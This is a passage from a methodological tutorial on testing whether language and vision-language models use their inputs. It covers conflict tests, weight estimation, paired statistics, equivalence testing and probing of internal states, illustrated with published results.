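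| Model | Original | Outline blacked out | Box blacked out | Object swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97 | 87 | 71 | 63 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96 | 83 | 59 | 50 |
| InternVL3-8B | 97 | 80 | 57 | 37 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96 | 90 | 74 | 35 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99 | 94 | 84 | 34 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93 | 75 | 44 | 27 |

Lan and colleagues stress that the models still wrongly answered "yes" to 27–63% of the swapped pictures, but the comparison with removal is just as informative. Blacking out the object along its outline lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's "yes" rate by only 5 points, while swapping the object lowered it by 65. The first result alone could suggest that the model hardly uses the object. The black shape probably still looked like the original object, while the new object was evidence for "no".

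The remaining "yes" answers probably come partly from the rest of the scene. Lan and colleagues measured the model's preference for "yes" as log p(yes) − log p(no). Swapping the object reduced this preference, but it stayed well above its level with no image. A baseball field still suggests a glove after the glove has been replaced. Some of these answers could also be correct, if the picture contained a second glove or the generator left part of the first one.

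### From whether to how much

To measure a weight too small to change the answer, like that of the half-weighted document in the first section, the experimenter changes each source by several amounts and fits a line to the results. The slope for each source is how much the output changes when that source changes by one unit and the others stay fixed.

Xie and Alanwar did this with six vision-language models and a marker on a ruled line. The picture showed the marker as a blob, and a sentence gave its position as a range, such as "between 0.4 and 0.6". The two sources disagreed slightly in most trials. The fitted line was:

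answer = c + w × (position in the picture) + u × (middle of the stated range)

The slope w is the weight on the picture. An ideal observer would set it according to the reliability of each source:

w* = σ_t² / (σ_v² + σ_t²)

Here σ_v is the model's typical error with the picture alone, and σ_t is its typical error with the text alone. If these are 0.05 and 0.10, the ideal weight on the picture is 0.0100/0.0125, or 0.8.

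They measured w at 36 combinations of blur and vagueness and plotted it against the ideal weight. The slope of that plot shows how far a model adjusts its weights as reliability changes. It would be 1 for an ideal observer and 0 for a model that never adjusts. It ranged from 0.11 for Phi-4-multimodal to 0.82 for Qwen3-VL-32B. If the ideal observer treats the text's error as a bell curve instead of a range with hard edges, the slopes run from 0.23 to 0.99. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's slope rises from 0.69 to 0.99 on the same answers, so whether it underuses the picture's reliability depends on which ideal observer it is compared with.

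An average weight can also hide what happens in single trials. Between 39% and 78% of the answers exactly matched the middle of the stated range. A weight of 0.3 on the picture often means that the model copies the text in most trials and reads the picture in the others, rather than blending the two in each trial.

They also varied the strength of the evidence against a prior leaning, in a test much like the blue banana. They recoloured objects in photographs, then faded the colour in steps. Each photograph came with two questions, one about the colour of "the banana" and one about the colour of "the object". Naming the object lowered the probability of the visible colour by 0.04 to 0.09 (6–12% in relative terms) when the colour was strong. The relative drop grew to 10–36% for five of the six models at the fourth level of fading. This measures only the effect of the word. The object looks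 like a banana under either question, so the full leaning towards yellow could be stronger.

### The weight of a prior answer

Kawada and Kellis estimated how much of a model's earlier preference survives when somebody suggests an answer. In one of their examples, the problem is 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, and a calculator reports 137. For each problem, they first measured how probable the model found various wrong values. They then suggested these values one at a time and measured the probabilities again. On a log scale, their relation is:

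final margin = k × prior margin + t

The prior margin is the log-probability of the suggested value minus that of the correct one, before the model sees the suggestion. The final margin is the same difference afterwards. The slope k, calculated across different wrong values for the same problem, measures how much of a difference in prior preference remains after the suggestion. The term t is the amount that the suggestion itself adds to the margin.

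For example, suppose two wrong values have prior margins of −6 and −2. If k is 0.5 and t is 10, their final margins are 7 and 9. The model now prefers either value to the truth, so we can't infer anything about k from its answers, but the gap between the margins has shrunk from 4 to 2.

Here k is the fraction of its prior margin that a model keeps after a suggestion. A Bayesian reasoner would have k = 1, and a low k means that the model gives its earlier view too little weight. Across nine models, k was between 0.20 and 0.65. It was between 0.30 and 0.85 when the suggested value came from a user, and between 0.00 and 0.44 when it came from a tool. Gemma-4-E4B kept 0.60 of its prior margin after a user's suggestion and none after a tool's. The strength of the suggestion is not part of k and was estimated separately at 7 to 36 natural-log units, where 7 units multiplies the odds by about 1,100.

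Kawada and Kellis also used logistic regression to predict whether the model adopted the suggested value. The coefficients on prior support, between about 0.07 and 0.49, are not on the same scale as k, because they also depend on how noisy the choices are. Only the slope between the margins can be compared with 1.

They compared values that the model already favoured to different degrees, rather than manipulating the prior, so the values may also differ in other ways. One obvious possibility is the last digit, which a model can check with little computation, but k differed by at most 0.10 between values with the right last digit and values with a wrong one.

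### The weight of a belief in observations

Li and colleagues put old and new evidence on a common scale. They told a model about earlier tosses of a coin, added m new tosses, and asked for an estimate. They varied the proportion of heads in the old tosses (π) and in the new ones (κ), and fitted:

estimate after the new tosses = c + aπ + Sκ

The slope a is how much the estimate still depends on the old proportion, and S is how much it depends on the new one. The weight of the old belief, measured in new observations, is:

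w = m × a/S

For an ideal observer who starts with no view about the coin and sees 64 tosses, then 16 more, a = 64/82 ≈ 0.78 and S = 16/82 ≈ 0.20. So w = 16 × 64/16 = 64, the true number of old tosses. If a model states all its estimates too close to 50%, both slopes shrink by the same factor and w does not change. The ideal value of a is below 1 and falls as new tosses accumulate, so a is not comparable with k in the previous experiment.

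The models gave the same 64 tosses very different weights depending on how the prompt presented them. Across nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, the tosses were worth 20 to 53 observations when the prompt listed them one by one, and 9 to 151 when it gave only the totals. The weight also depended on the question. When Li and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, the list was worth 24 observations and the totals 128. When they asked for the probability of heads on the next toss, the list was worth 53 and the totals 42, although both questions have the same ideal answer.

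When three of the models reasoned in writing first, they wrote down the totals and calculated from them. The 64 tosses then counted as 58 to 67 tosses in either form. The information had been in the prompt before, so the earlier distortions came from how the models used it.

### When a conflict test misleads

An implausible replacement can change the output because it looks odd, whichever answer it points to. "Remain still", for example, is an unusual instruction for a robot trained to move objects. *DERAIL* addressed this by training OpenVLA-OFT on 100 examples of staying still. When the model was then given the instruction in the middle of a task, the arm still travelled 41 cm on average over the next 100 steps, so unfamiliar wording alone does not explain the failure to stop. For edited pictures, the control is an edit that leaves the answer unchanged. Xie and Alanwar recoloured some objects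 in the objects' usual colour, which shows whether recolouring itself disturbs the model.

A model may also be right to distrust the contradicting input. Suppose that a source is correct a fraction r of the time, and that when it errs it gives this particular wrong value with probability ν. By the formula that Kawada and Kellis use for a rational receiver, its message should shift the log-odds towards the suggested value by:

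log(r/(1 − r)) − log ν

For a source that is right 80% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over nine wrong values, the shift is log 36. If the model had good grounds to favour its own answer by 100 to 1, it should still favour it by about 3 to 1 afterwards. Its answer would not change, and an experimenter who expected a change would wrongly conclude that the model had neglected the source. When the source is a document or tool output, the experimenter therefore needs to state how reliable it is. Robot instructions avoid this problem because the user decides what the task is.

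Following the contradicting input can also be a mistake. Kawada and Kellis asked models to check a proposed solution to a logic puzzle and, in a separate run, to solve the puzzle with that proposal in the prompt. When solving, the models adopted 93–100% of the invalid proposals that they rejected when checking. A separate check like this shows whether a model can recognise that the new input is wrong, which can't be determined from its answer under conflict alone.

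Finally, behaviour under conflict may differ from behaviour when the inputs agree. π0.5 completes about 98% of ordinary Object tasks, yet it completed neither candidate task in 42% of the swapped episodes, which present a conflict that never occurs in the standard benchmark. A model may also handle large conflicts differently from small ones, because it can be reasonable to discard one source instead of compromising when the two are far apart. In the marker experiment, the pictured position fell outside the stated range in 39% of the conflict trials, so no single position could match both sources.

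The wording of the prompt matters too. When Xie and Alanwar stopped telling the models to combine the picture and the text, Phi-4-multimodal's slope against the ideal weights rose from 0.11 to 0.29 and Idefics3-8B's fell from 0.25 to 0.21. An experimenter can vary how much the sources disagree, starting from no disagreement, and keep the prompt as close as possible to the one normally used. If the estimated weight stays the same as the disagreement shrinks, it is more likely to hold when the sources agree.

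## Measure the effect and decide when it is zero

Most studies summarise the difference between a model's outputs with and without the ablation by comparing accuracy. This can make an input look unused, because accuracy changes only when an answer goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

### Choosing an outcome

The table shows four invented questions, each asked with and without an input. The margin is the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the most probable wrong answer.

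| Question | Right answer, with → without | Best wrong answer, with → without | Change in log-probability | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 → 0.55 | 0.03 → 0.30 | −0.55 | −2.85 |
| B | 0.10 → 0.02 | 0.80 → 0.90 | −1.61 | −1.73 |
| C | 0.60 → 0.30 | 0.30 → 0.10 | −0.69 | +0.41 |
| D | 0.20 → 0.20 | 0.70 (yellow) → 0.70 (green) | 0 | 0 |

Accuracy stays the same on all four. The input supported the right answer on A and B, but the model answers A correctly and B incorrectly with or without it. On C, the right answer loses half its probability, but the best wrong answer loses even more, because the lost probability goes to many minor replies, such as different ways of saying "unknown". The log-probability measures how much support the right answer lost, and the margin measures how close the model is to giving a wrong one. On D, the model switches from one wrong answer to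 another, which only a count of changed answers detects.

Lan and colleagues measured the models' margin between "yes" and "no" on their altered pictures. Blacking out the object along its outline lowered the average margin from 4.56 to 2.20, so the typical odds on "yes" fell from about 96 to 1 to about 9 to 1. The models still usually answered "yes" (see the previous section).

Log-probabilities depend on the exact wording the experimenter scores. Lan and colleagues also asked the models for a list of likely objects and measured the probability that the reply began with the object's name. It was 0.0007 for the original pictures and 0.0001 after the swap. They infer that the object is only weakly encoded even when it is visible. But the models nearly always answered "yes" when asked about the object directly, so a simpler explanation is that such lists usually begin with some other word.

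A score near its floor or ceiling can also hide an effect. In *Beyond Plausible Prediction*, Hu, Cristea and colleagues (2026) had models decide whether a web agent should carry out an action, ask the user first or block it. The models received the context alone or with a prediction of what the action would do. Adding the prediction lowered Llama-3.1-8B's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the three kinds of case) by 15.6 points. Qwen3-8B's rose by 0.3 points (95% interval −0.1 to 0.9).

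The prediction mostly moved Llama from asking to blocking. Qwen had no room to move that way, because with the context alone it already blocked every action it should have blocked and asked in only 0.2% of the cases that called for asking. Its small change is therefore weak evidence that it did not use the prediction.

### Comparing the same questions

In an invented example, a model answers 200 questions with and without a document. It gets 140 right with the document and 120 without it:

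| | Right without | Wrong without |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with** | 110 | 30 |
| **Wrong with** | 10 | 50 |

Call the 30 questions that it gets right only with the document gains (G), and the 10 that it gets right only without it losses (L). The effect is (G − L)/N = 20/200 = 0.10. Its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary across samples of questions, is:

SE = √{[(G + L)/N − ((G − L)/N)²] / N} = √{(0.20 − 0.01)/200} ≈ 0.031

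The 95% interval is 0.10 ± 1.96 × 0.031, or about 0.04 to 0.16. An experimenter who ignored the pairing would get a standard error of √{(0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4)/200} ≈ 0.047 and an interval of about 0.01 to 0.19. The unpaired interval is wider because it allows for one set of questions being easier than the other, which cannot happen when both sets are the same.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates how large a difference must be to reach significance on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, for a model that solves about half of them. An unpaired comparison needs a difference of about 11 points and a paired one about 8. Pairing and averaging over repeated runs together reduce this to between 2 and 4 points.

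Pairing is possible only if the experimenter records which result belongs to which question. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) had 5,000 results per condition but did not link them across conditions, so its equivalence test compared averages from only three runs. The paper calls the resulting claim suggestive.

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. If the 200 questions came from 20 documents, one badly scanned document could change ten answers at once. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends standard errors that account for this grouping. The normal approximation behind the 1.96 can also fail when there are few questions, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using it with fewer than a few hundred.

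### No net effect, but 40 changed outcomes

Now suppose that the model gets 120 questions right in both conditions, 20 only with the document and 20 only without it. Accuracy is 70% either way, so the net effect is zero. But 40 of the 200 outcomes changed, and the 95% interval for the net effect still runs from about −6 to +6 points.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 1,707 comparisons between a model and a compressed version of it. The two versions had the same accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. In the most extreme case, compression turned 34 of 198 answers from right to wrong and another 34 from wrong to right, so the share of outcomes that changed, (G + L)/N, was 34%. Compression removes precision from a model's numbers rather than information from its input, but the same arithmetic applies to input ablation.

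### Repeating the same condition

Some of the 40 changes might have occurred anyway, because a language model's output is usually partly random. To find out, the experimenter has to run each condition at least twice.

For one question, let p be the chance of a right answer with the document and q the chance without it. Two independent runs with the document have different outcomes with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs without it with probability 2q(1 − q). One run of each kind differs with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the two same-condition rates gives:

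p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

A square is never negative, so questions where the document helps cannot cancel out questions where it does harm. In the example, 20% of outcomes changed between conditions. If two runs with the document differ on 12% of questions and two runs without it on 10%, the excess is 20 − 11 = 9%. Removing the document then typically changed the chance of a right answer by about √0.09 = 0.3, although accuracy did not change at all. If repeated runs of the same condition also differ on 20% of questions, the 40 changes are no evidence of use. (The excess is itself an estimate and needs an interval.)

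Making a model always choose its most probable word can make repeated runs identical, but an irrelevant edit may still change the answer when the top choices are almost equally probable. The experimenter therefore needs the irrelevant-removal control from the earlier section to see how many answers change when irrelevant input is removed.

Wang separates variation between runs from variation due to the choice of questions. In paired comparisons, the variation between runs is typically larger, so averaging several runs helps a lot, but it cannot make up for having too few questions.

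An effect can reverse when the whole experiment is repeated. *Accuracy and Cost Claims Do Not Survive Re-Execution in Agentic VideoQA* (2026) compared two versions of an agent that answers questions about videos, on 1,283 matched pairs. The "dynamic" version was ahead by 5.3 points on multiple-choice questions and 9.0 on open ones. In a second run, it was behind by 3.2 and 4.7 points. Independent randomness in each answer would mostly average out over so many pairs, so something probably changed for many questions at once. An interval calculated from one run would not have accounted for such a change.

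### Claiming that there is no effect

A test that finds no significant difference does not establish that the input has no effect. With only 20 questions, two gains and two losses, the test would also have found no significant difference, but the 95% interval would have extended about 20 percentage points on either side of zero.

To support a claim of no effect, the experimenter needs an *equivalence test*. Before the experiment, they state the largest effect that would be too small to matter, called the equivalence margin. They then test separately whether the effect is below plus the margin and whether it is above minus the margin, each at the 5% level. Both tests succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the effect lies entirely between these two limits.

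In the example with 20 gains and 20 losses, the 90% interval is about ±5.2 points. The claim would fail with a margin of 5 points and pass with a margin of 6, so an experimenter who chose the margin afterwards could get either result. The margin also changed the results in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), which tested ten pairs of model designs and found five equivalent with a margin of 0.02 in the loss and all ten equivalent with a margin of 0.03.

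The margin should depend on the purpose of the test. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) chose 5 points because the groups of models it compared differed by 30 to 48 points, and also reported results for margins of 3 and 7 points. For an input ablation, a natural scale is the gain from isolated evidence. If that evidence adds 40 points, an experimenter might decide that anything below 4 points is negligible. If it adds nothing, the gain cannot serve as a scale, and the recovered fraction is also undefined.

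An experimenter who did not fix a margin in advance can still report which effects the data exclude. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) estimated one effect at −0.088 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.190 to 0.012. The paper reports that the data rule out effects of 0.174 or more, but does not call this equivalence. In a very large test, an effect far too small to matter can differ significantly from zero. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) had more than 11,000 paired trials, which is enough for this to happen.

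Equivalence takes more questions than many people expect. Singh gives a formula for the number needed when the true effect is zero, where d is the share of outcomes that change and m is the margin:

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × d / m²

For one comparison of 1,000 questions, in which 17.66% of outcomes changed, this gives a requirement of 2,730 questions for a margin of 2 points. Singh states that this number gives an 80% chance of success, but the true chance is about 60% because the 0.84 allows for failure in only one of the two tests. Replacing 0.84 with 1.28 gives an 80% chance and raises the requirement to about 3,780 questions.

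Published claims rarely meet this standard. Singh audited 16 claims that a compressed model was as good as the original and found none with a margin stated in advance.

### Subgroups

An average effect can be small because only a few questions need the input. In Hu and colleagues' study, the prediction lowered Llama's accuracy by 49.1 points on cases that called for asking the user and raised it by 1.9 points on cases that called for blocking. The asking cases made up about 14% of the test, so plain accuracy over all 3,000 cases fell by only 5.4 points.

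It is best to choose subgroups by features of the questions, before seeing the results. If the experimenter picks the 30 questions that the model got right only with the document, some will be there by chance, and the model will get those right without the document in another run. A second run is needed even when the subgroups agree. In the video experiment, the dynamic version was ahead in all 11 subgroups in the first run and behind in all 11 in the second.

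Finding a significant effect in one subgroup but not in another does not show that the two effects differ. Suppose the effects are 8 ± 6 points and 4 ± 6 points. Only the first is significant, but the difference between them is 4 ± 8.5 points, so the true difference could easily be zero.

### Many ablations

Each additional test is another chance of a false finding. If an experimenter removes 20 inputs that have no effect and tests each independently at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

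A common remedy is Holm's correction. The experimenter sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then multiplies the first by the number of tests, the second by one fewer, and so on. The procedure stops at the first result that is no longer below 0.05. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026), which tests how typing and speech errors affect agents, applies the correction across all combinations of model, benchmark and condition. It also runs each combination five times and compares the same questions with and without errors.

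A corrected p-value depends on which tests count as one family. *After the Fix* (2026), a study of how AI agents reuse corrected experience, made 24 paired comparisons in three families. One comparison had a corrected p-value of 0.025 within its family of six, but 0.075 when the correction covered all 24. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects for every comparison it runs, so nobody can shrink the family by reporting only the interesting ones.

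Hu and colleagues report 48 intervals for their input ablation and state that they did not adjust them for multiple comparisons. Llama's 49-point loss would still be distinguishable from zero after any reasonable correction, but a small improvement in one of its cost scores (−0.048, with an interval from −0.092 to −0.003) would not.

Corrections also affect how many controls an experimenter needs. *Refit the Probe* (2026) compared each of eight ablations of a model's internal states with 500 random removals. The smallest p-value this allows is 1/501, about 0.002, or 0.016 after multiplying by eight to correct for the number of ablations. With only 100 random removals, the smallest corrected value would have been 0.08, so no ablation could have reached significance, however large its effect.

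Some studies require an effect to be large as well as statistically significant. For its main comparisons, *Unified Agent* (2026) requires a corrected p-value below 0.05 and an estimated difference of at least 0.10. This rule prevents a trivial effect from counting as a finding just because the sample is large, but an ablation that fails it may still have a nonzero effect, such as 0.09.

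## Look inside the model for information that does not reach the answer

The tests so far compare a model's outputs. If a model calls a banana yellow whatever colour the photograph shows, those tests cannot show whether the model's internal states encoded the banana's actual colour. With an open-weight model, an experimenter can examine those states directly.

### What a probe measures

The usual tool is a probe, a small model trained on those states. To build one for colour, the experimenter runs the main model on many photographs of fruit, saves an internal state h from each run, and labels it with the fruit's true colour. The probe learns to predict the label from h, while the main model stays unchanged. The experimenter then tests the probe on new photographs. A linear probe gives each colour a score, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in h plus a constant, and picks the colour with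 the highest score:

scores = Wh + b

A successful probe shows that the colour can be read from the states, but not that the model uses it. Suppose a state consists of two numbers, one for the kind of fruit and one for its colour, and the model's later layers multiply the colour number by zero. A probe could read the colour perfectly, but changing the colour number would never change the answer. This can happen because the probe learns its own weights, which may differ from those of the later layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, therefore recommend using probes to generate hypotheses and testing those hypotheses with other experiments.

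### Erase a property and measure the change

One such experiment erases the property from the states. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, set out the procedure:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the states.
2. Remove from every state the directions that the probe reads.
3. Train a new probe on the altered states and remove its directions too. Repeat until a probe does hardly better than always giving the most common label.
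4. Pass the altered states to the rest of the model and measure how its output changes.
5. Remove the same number of random directions instead, and compare.

For a single direction w, the altered state is:

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

If h is (3, 1) and w is (1, 1), then h·w is 4 and ‖w‖² is 2, so h′ is (3, 1) − 2 × (1, 1) = (1, −1). A probe that adds the two numbers outputs zero for this and every other altered state.

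In the final layer of BERT, an early language model that predicts words, linear probes correctly identified whether a word began a phrase 85.1% of the time and whether it ended one 83.1% of the time. Always guessing the most common label would be right about 59% of the time. Erasing this information did not reduce word-prediction accuracy, which was 94.0% before and 94.2% and 94.3% after the two erasures. Across six grammatical properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much erasure hurt word prediction, though six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

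In those runs BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, erasing information about where phrases begin lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and erasing information about where they end lowered it to 56.2%. Both drops were slightly larger than those from random removal, so phrase boundaries had a small effect on this harder task. Erasing this information from the final layer does not affect any use of it in earlier layers, and when the word was hidden, phrase boundaries mattered more in the middle layers.

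The method had a more serious problem, which was that it often removed too much. BERT's states contain 768 numbers, and erasing grammatical roles (such as subject and object) took 738 directions. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran the experiment on three of the six properties and tried two more precise methods. Mean projection removes one direction per label, the one that runs from the average state of all other words to the average state of words with that label. LEACE provably removes all the information that a linear probe could read. These are the percentages of words predicted correctly after targeted and then random removal, from a starting point of 94.1%:

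| Method | Grammatical role | Detailed word class | Broad word class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 7.1, 12.3 | 12.3, 56.5 | 61.9, 89.7 |
| Same method, rerun | 8.7, 4.7 | 14.6, 4.9 | 73.0, 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5, 94.0 | 65.4, 93.9 | 86.9, 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8, 93.7 | 71.0, 94.0 | 90.2, 94.0 |

In the rerun of the old method, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so those results gave no evidence that BERT used either. With the newer methods, targeted removal did more damage than random removal for all three, but the drops were much smaller. Erasing grammatical roles lowered performance by 87 points in the original experiment and by only 7 to 15 points with the newer methods, so most of the original loss probably came from other information that the old method also removed.

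Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not retest phrase boundaries because the data were unavailable. But removing too much information makes a property look more important than it is, so excess removal cannot explain why erasing phrase boundaries did no harm.

If erasing information from a model's internal representations leaves its output unchanged, incomplete removal could be the reason. Linear erasure methods remove only what a linear probe can read, and later layers may recover the rest. When Elazar and colleagues erased broad word classes from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers could still read them with an accuracy only 6 to 13 points below normal. Unchanged output after erasure is therefore as hard to interpret as unchanged output after removing one of two redundant inputs.

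### The right value behind a wrong answer

Karim and colleagues used probes to examine a model's errors. Their prompts set KEY1 to one word and KEY2 to another, with filler after each, and the model must then give KEY1's word. They redacted some of these prompts in the experiments described earlier. To make the task harder, they scattered 12 copies of KEY2's word through the filler. In a second task, one key receives three values in turn, and the model must give the first.

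Karim and colleagues separate two kinds of error. The model may output something that isn't one of about 50 candidate words, or it may output the wrong candidate. They ran Qwen2.5-3B on 800 prompts per condition and trained a linear probe on half of them, using the state at the position where the model must answer. They then tested the probe on the wrong-candidate errors in the other half. In the condition with the best result, that was about 200 errors. These are the percentages correct:

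| Task and filler length | Model, all prompts | Probe on errors, input layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEY1, 256 tokens | 20.0 | 1.9 | 8.3 | 73.9 |
| KEY1, 512 tokens | 0.0 | 0.8 | 2.9 | 39.0 |
| First of three values, 256 tokens | 6.9 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 35.4 |
| First of three values, 512 tokens | 0.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 12.4 |

In the easiest condition, the probe recovered the right value in 74% of the cases the model got wrong, compared with about 2% by chance. The paper concludes that the model encodes the answer but fails to route it to the output.

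The 2% baseline is a low bar because it assumes a guess among all 50 candidates. A probe that could tell which two words the prompt had assigned, but not which one belonged to KEY1, would be right half the time. The 73.9% result is clearly above that, but the 39.0% result is not. In the task with three values, the equivalent baseline is a third, and the probe reached at most 35.4%. The other conditions show that some trace of the right word survives, but only the 73.9% result shows that the state distinguishes the right word from its competitor.

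Even there, the probe may not have found anything hidden. The model computes its output from the final layer in a nearly linear step, so a linear probe on that layer can succeed just because the right word came a close second. In a similar run, the right word trailed the best wrong candidate by an average of 1.8 natural-log units with 256 tokens of filler and by 7.3 with 512. The probe did best where the model was closest to answering correctly, which looks more as if the model used the information too little than as if it didn't use it at all. Counting how often the right word was the model's second choice would help to settle this. If it was second in about 74% of the errors, the probe added little to what the output probabilities already showed.

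Karim and colleagues also give a way to prove that the model left information unused. If the probe's answers convey more about the true value than the model's answers do, the state must contain information that the model didn't use. They estimate that the probe's answers convey about 2.3 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and the model's at least 0.45. But the proof needs a maximum for the model, and 0.45 is only a minimum. The true figure could be much higher, because systematic wrong answers can convey a lot. They describe the 2.3 as a proxy too, since it covers only errors. These estimates therefore don't prove that the gap exists, though it may well be real.

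### Errors about colour, material and shape

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) tried to measure what share of a model's errors involve evidence that the model encoded. They tested two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, both now several generations old, on 6,074 photographs of everyday scenes. Each question asked for the colour, material or shape of a named object and listed the possible answers. LLaVA got 39.2% of the questions wrong.

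Veikherman and colleagues' probe uses the model's own vocabulary. A model's output layer normally turns the last state into a score for every word. They apply it to the state of each image patch at every layer, which ranks all the words by how strongly that patch supports them. If "red" ranks above eight of the ten other colours, the patch scores 0.8 for red. They average the scores over the patches inside the object's outline to get one number per layer. A simple classifier, trained on human annotations of which attributes each object has or lacks, then predicts from these numbers whether the object is red.

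A second probe checks whether the model's internals locate the object. The best combination of the two probes ranked an attribute the object had above one it lacked about 95% of the time for LLaVA and 91% for Qwen, compared with 50% for guessing.

Veikherman and colleagues counted a wrong answer as a failure to use encoded evidence when both probes were positive for the correct answer. By this count, such failures made up 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

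### Bounds for an imperfect probe

A probe can detect evidence that isn't there or miss evidence that is. To allow for this, Veikherman and colleagues alter the photographs in two ways that leave the right answer unchanged. One adds noise to the object, and the other blurs everything around it. Let d be the share of the original errors in which the probe detects the evidence, d₋ the share after adding noise, and d₊ the share after blurring the surroundings. The true share of errors with encoded evidence, μ, then satisfies:

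1 − (1 − d)/(1 − d₋) ≤ μ ≤ d/d₊

Suppose a model makes errors on 100 photographs (the numbers are invented). The probe detects the evidence in 80 of the original photographs, in 50 after the noise and in 90 after the blurring. It therefore misses the evidence in 20 of the originals and 50 of the noisy versions, so the lower bound is 1 − 20/50 = 0.60. The upper bound is 80/90, or about 0.89.

The lower bound depends on the assumption that, in errors where the evidence is absent, the probe detects nothing at least as often as it does on the noisy photographs, which here means at least half the time. The probe detected nothing in only 20 errors, so at most 40 can lack the evidence and at least 60 must have it. The upper bound depends on a similar assumption, that where the evidence is present, the probe detects it at least as often as it does after the blurring.

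The assumption can fail. Suppose that only 50 of the 100 errors have encoded evidence and the probe detects it in 45 of them. In the other 50, which have no encoded evidence, the surroundings cause the probe to report evidence in 35. The total is again 80 detections and 20 misses, so the lower bound is still 60%, although the true share is 50%. The probe reported no evidence in only 15 of the 50 cases without it, or 30%, whereas the assumption required 50%.

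For the real models, the lower bounds were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. Under the formula, these bounds imply that the noise made the probe miss the evidence in about 69% of LLaVA's errors and 77% of Qwen's. The bounds therefore assume that, among errors that lack the evidence, the probe wrongly detects it in no more than 31% for LLaVA and 23% for Qwen.

The weaker claim that most errors involve encoded evidence would hold even with a false detection rate of up to 69% for LLaVA, because 1 − 0.156/0.31 is about 0.5, and up to 40% for Qwen. This claim is therefore fairly safe for LLaVA and less so for Qwen, but the exact bounds depend on how much noise the experimenters added. They used a noise level of 30%, at which a person can still see the answer. At 90%, the probe detected evidence in only 10.4% of LLaVA's errors, and the same formula would have given a "lower bound" of about 83%.

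### What a successful probe may be reading

A probe may rely on clues that are only correlated with the right answer. For example, a yellow banana may be photographed in such poor light that the model's states do not encode its colour. The states may still encode that the object is a banana, and the model's association between bananas and yellow could move "yellow" up the ranking. The probe's result would then wrongly suggest that the model had obtained the colour from the photograph. Adding noise to the object cannot reveal this error, because the noise hides the banana's shape as well as its colour.

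Researchers have several controls for misleading probes. Barez and colleagues recommend *control tasks*, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. The experimenter gives each word an arbitrary label, keeps that label wherever the word occurs, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real property − accuracy on the control task

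A probe that scores 90% on the real property and 85% on arbitrary labels has a selectivity of only 5 points, and may have memorised which words go with which labels. If it scored 40% on the arbitrary labels, memorising would be a much poorer explanation. *A Failure of Imagination* (Singh, He and Linzen, 2026) uses a related control and also retrains its probes on a model with random weights, which shows how much a probe can get from the surface of the input alone. Neither control addresses the problem in the banana example, because arbitrary labels have no natural clues attached to them and a random model has no associations with fruit.

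Testing on held-out values helps with part of the problem. Veikherman and colleagues trained their probe on every colour except one and tested it on the missing colour, and did the same for materials and shapes. The probe still worked better than the alternatives they tried, so it did not depend on having learned, say, that fire engines in the training photographs are red. But the word rankings come from the tested model, so they still reflect that model's own associations. Photographs of objects in unusual colours would be a stronger test, because if the probe detects blue in a blue banana, the association between bananas and yellow cannot be the reason.

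A probe may also do part of the work that the model failed to do. Veikherman and colleagues give their probe the outline of the object, while the model has to find the traffic light in scenes that average more than 17 objects. Their second probe partly addresses this problem by checking that the model can locate the object. Karim and colleagues always ask for KEY1, so their probe can learn to report KEY1's value without using the question. An experimenter could ask for KEY2 in half of the prompts and train a single probe to report the requested value. If the probe still succeeds, the model's internal state stores both values and distinguishes the requested one.

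Another difficulty is that Veikherman and colleagues test only the correct answer. Suppose the light is red and the model answers "green". "Red" might rank above nine of the ten other colours, which could be enough for a positive result, even though "green" ranks above all ten. The model's answer would then match its internal evidence, and the fault would lie in how it encoded the picture. Probing the model's wrong answer as well would reveal such cases.

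A probe can far outperform a model even on trivial tasks. *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) tested four leading models of the time, which on average were 86.7% accurate at judging whether two circles overlapped and 56.8% accurate at counting how often two lines crossed. Linear probes on the image-processing parts of two small open models solved the same tasks with at least 99.47% accuracy. The paper concludes that the language model fails to decode what the image component provides. That is plausible, but the probes had trained on these exact tasks and the four models had not, and the probes were applied to different models from the four that did poorly. A fairer comparison would train the small models on the same examples as their probes.

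### What an unsuccessful probe may have missed

A probe's failure is weaker evidence than its success. A linear probe on the two switches from the first section, for example, would do no better than chance.

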